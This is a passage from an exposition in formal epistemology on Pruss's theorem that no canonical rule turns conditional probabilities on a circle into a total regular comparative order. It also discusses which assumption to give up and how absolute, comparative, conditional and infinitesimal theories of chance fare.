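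The class rule can't rank all events on the spinner. All points are equally likely, so they form a single class, and any arc contains infinitely many of them. We can compare finite sets by counting and arcs by length, but neither method settles how to compare two arcs of equal length when only one includes its endpoints.

Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, considers a point that falls at random between 0 and 1, where intervals of equal length that include both their endpoints are equally likely. The interval from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore ties with the one from 0.8 to 0.9. If we remove the point 0.2, regularity and additivity make the first interval strictly less likely than it was, so it must rank below the second. But given that the point falls in one of the two intervals, each still has probability 1/2. The ratio rule and the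 difference rule both give a tie, and a rule based on containment doesn't break it, because neither interval contains the other.

Thong left open whether a better rule might exist. In *There is no canonical way to define a regular comparative probability* (2024), Pruss ruled out any rule that uses only the conditional probabilities of events built from the two being compared. Let A be the interval from 0 to 1/4 and B the interval from 1/4 to 1/2, both without their endpoints. Swapping A and B changes none of these conditional probabilities, so a rule that ranks every pair must make them tie. The same is true if B includes the point 1/2, so by transitivity the two versions of B tie with each other. But the version with the extra point should be more likely.

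A rule that also uses other events, such as the point 1/2 by itself, could avoid this argument. The 2025 theorem covers such rules too.

### The impossibility theorem

Suitable orders exist. For any primitive conditional probability, we can find infinitesimal probabilities that agree with it and give every possible event a positive value, and we can rank events by those values. But many orders can fit the same conditional probabilities, so picking one adds information. Pruss imagines someone making the choice by defining the right order as the one God prefers.

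His condition of canonicity excludes such definitions. Suppose we can match the points of two spaces one to one so that all conditional probabilities agree. A canonical rule must then rank matching events in the same way, even if one space is a dartboard and the other is a region of another galaxy that an asteroid is about to hit.

The events in the theorem are arcs of a circle, including single points, and unions of sequences of arcs. Pruss assumes strong rotational invariance, which means that rotating an event doesn't change its probability given any condition that contains both the original event and the rotated one. Earlier results guarantee that some conditional probabilities have this property. Let H be the half of the circle from 0° up to but not including 180°, and let K be the other half.

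Suppose a canonical rule always produces a transitive order and always ranks an event above any smaller event it contains. Pruss proves that under strong rotational invariance, this rule can't make H at least as likely as K, or K at least as likely as H. A total order would have to do one or the other, so no canonical rule turns every conditional probability on the circle into a total, regular order that satisfies de Finetti's axioms. A partial order could leave H and K unranked, but it couldn't then represent the judgement that a fair spinner is equally likely to stop in either half.

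The proof moves a single point from H to K without changing any conditional probability:

1. Choose an irrational multiple of 180°, such as 180°/√2, or about 127.3°. Start at 0° and keep adding this angle, subtracting 180° whenever the total passes 180°. The resulting points, 0°, 127.3°, 74.6°, 21.8° and so on, all lie in H and never repeat.
2. Move each of these points to the position of the next one. This leaves 0° empty and fills every other position in H.
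3. Make the matching sequence in K, starting with 180° and 307.3°. Move each point after the first back to the position of the one before. The point that was at 180° no longer has a position in K, so move it to 0°.
4. Rotate the whole circle by 180°.

We can divide the circle into pieces and rotate each piece by a fixed angle, so strong rotational invariance guarantees that the conditional probabilities stay the same. After these rotations, the points of H fill all of K except 180°, and the points of K fill H and 180°.

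Suppose H was at least as likely as K. Then, by canonicity, "K without 180°" must be at least as likely as "H with 180°". But "K without 180°" is less likely than K, K is no more likely than H, and H is less likely than "H with 180°", so "K without 180°" must also be less likely than "H with 180°", which is a contradiction. The same argument with the halves swapped shows that K can't be at least as likely as H either.

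No such rearrangement is possible in a finite space. If every point in a finite row moved up one place, there would be no place for the last point.

### Which assumption to give up

One could give up regularity. If a single point is no more likely than the impossible event, adding 180° to H makes no difference and the proof fails. Thong lists de Finetti, Koopman, Arthur Paul Pedersen and Nicholas DiBella as defenders of regularity for orders, and Timothy Williamson, Matthew Parker and Pruss, in an earlier paper, as opponents. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* also rejects regularity for numerical probabilities, because moving a set of outcomes without changing its shape can change its regular probability. Physical laws that are the same everywhere could not then determine regular chances. *Fair Infinite Lotteries*, however, defends a weak version of regularity for comparisons of confidence.

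Giving up totality causes a different problem. De Finetti seems to have had in mind a partial order in which A ranks above B if A contains B, or if A happening without B is strictly more likely than B happening without A. Pruss proves that this satisfies the axioms for partial orders. But if we read it as a complete definition, two different events can never tie, so the two sides of a fair coin are unranked rather than equally likely.

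We can't simply add the missing ties. Suppose heads ties with tails, and compare tails with the event that the coin lands heads or an unrelated dart hits the exact centre of a target. This event contains heads, so it ranks above heads and therefore above tails. But the part of this event outside tails and the part of tails outside this event each have probability 1/2, so de Finetti's rule does not rank the two events.

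One could also deny that the two halves of the circle must be equally likely. In a fair lottery over the integers, the even tickets need not be exactly as likely as the odd ones. Pruss accepts that regularity allows several kinds of uniform spinner. If we double each angle from one spinner, subtracting 360° where necessary, the result also seems uniform. But each angle now comes from two original angles, so it is twice as likely as a single angle was before. Pruss replies that at least one kind of uniform spinner should have equally likely halves, and that it would be strange if that kind could not also have strong rotational invariance.

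Some readers may accept only weak rotational invariance, which requires a conditional probability to stay the same when we rotate both the event and the condition. Pruss doesn't know whether the theorem holds under this assumption. It does hold under weak invariance for reflections, because that implies strong invariance for reflections, and therefore for rotations, since any rotation is two reflections in a row.

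Canonicity may also seem too strict, because the rearrangement in the proof scatters neighbouring points around the circle. One might want an order to depend on the distances between points, as Bartha's ratios depend on the arrangement of lottery tickets. Such an order would depend on geometry as well as conditional probabilities, which is compatible with Pruss's conclusion that conditional probabilities are not enough.

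A less drastic option is to weaken additivity. In the 2024 post about canonical definitions, Pruss suggested keeping only the half that lets us add outcomes to both sides, and requiring that if two events have no outcome in common and aren't both impossible, at least one of them is less likely than their union. The ratio rule satisfies both requirements. But "a face or an edge" still ties with "a face or a corner", and we can't restore the complement rule because it would imply the half of additivity that we gave up. If A ∪ C is at least as likely as B ∪ C, we could take complements, add C to both sides and take complements again to show that A is at least as likely as B.

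### Two standards for a theory of chance

Pruss wants a theory of objective chance to meet two standards. It should capture all the probabilistic facts (comprehensiveness), and it should not add anything that isn't among them (non-superfluity). A theory can be useful without meeting either, just as physicists learn a great deal from models that ignore friction. The table gives Pruss's assessment of four kinds of theory:

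| Theory | What it leaves out | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute probabilities | Comparisons between events of probability zero | Nothing |
| Comparative probability order | How much more likely one event is, if there is little to compare it with | Nothing |
| Primitive conditional probabilities | Some strict comparisons, because of the theorem | Nothing |
| Infinitesimal probabilities | Probably nothing | Arbitrary choices of numbers |

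To answer "nothing" for absolute probabilities is to assume that the world contains continuously varying chances, as in radioactive decay. But a human mind can probably hold only finitely many degrees of confidence, so a theory of a person's beliefs with infinitely many would add degrees that the person doesn't have.

The problem with orderings is clearest in a world where the only chance event is one toss of an unfair coin. Heads is ranked as more likely than tails, but there is no hundred-sided die to compare the coin with, so the ordering doesn't determine by how much. People who identify chance with actual frequency will deny that there is any further fact about how much more likely heads is.

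Pruss's conclusion about conditional probabilities depends not only on the theorem but also on the assumptions that every chance situation has a correct order satisfying the usual axioms, and that everything in this order is a real fact about chance. Someone can accept the mathematics but doubt that a spinner is less likely to stop in a half-circle if one point is removed from it. That person would conclude from the theorem only that the axioms require more distinctions than chance contains.

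Infinitesimals can make these distinctions, but Pruss objects that they also carry surplus information. Suppose a die lands on a face, an edge or a corner with probabilities 1 − ε, 2ε/3 and ε/3, where ε is an infinitesimal. Replacing ε with ε² throughout would change the conditional probabilities at most infinitesimally and would preserve the ranking of all events, even for many independent throws. But it would give an edge a different probability, and it is hard to see what fact about the die could make one value rather than the other correct.

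This charge of arbitrariness applies even to simple, explicit number systems, unlike Hájek's complaint about ineffability, because those systems contain both ε and ε². But some choices of infinitesimal are not arbitrary. In the earlier example with two throws, it mattered whether a corner was assigned ε² or ε³.

### Three ways out

If none of the four theories meets both standards, we could combine two of them. Chance might have a numerical side and a comparative side, neither derivable from the other. Absolute probabilities would measure how unfair the single coin is, and an order would rank the events of probability zero. We could also combine an order with primitive conditional probabilities. Pruss finds such combinations inelegant. They also need extra rules to keep the numbers and the order consistent, and the combined theory would have to explain why two independent kinds of fact always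 obey those rules.

Another response is to develop a different theory from Koopman's comparisons between conditional events, which Pruss suggests and James Hawthorne has since worked out in detail. In the world with a single coin, we could compare heads with the event that a many-sided die shows a low number, given that someone throws it. No one throws such a die there, but we might still learn from the comparison how unfair the coin is. The main objection is that the chance of heads would then depend on dice that don't exist. Adding these dice may also break the rule against adding anything, unless the probabilistic facts include facts about what would have happened.

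The remaining response is to reject one of the criticisms. We could keep absolute probabilities, as most mathematicians and statisticians do, and deny that a spinner is more likely to stop at a particular point than 0 is to equal 1. But the spinner can stop at that point, and we would have to give up the judgement that multiples of 5 degrees are 1.6 times as likely as multiples of 8. Alternatively, we could treat the order as fundamental and deny that there is any fact about how biased the single coin is. In a world with only one toss, a 0.51 chance of heads would then be no different from a 0.99 chance.
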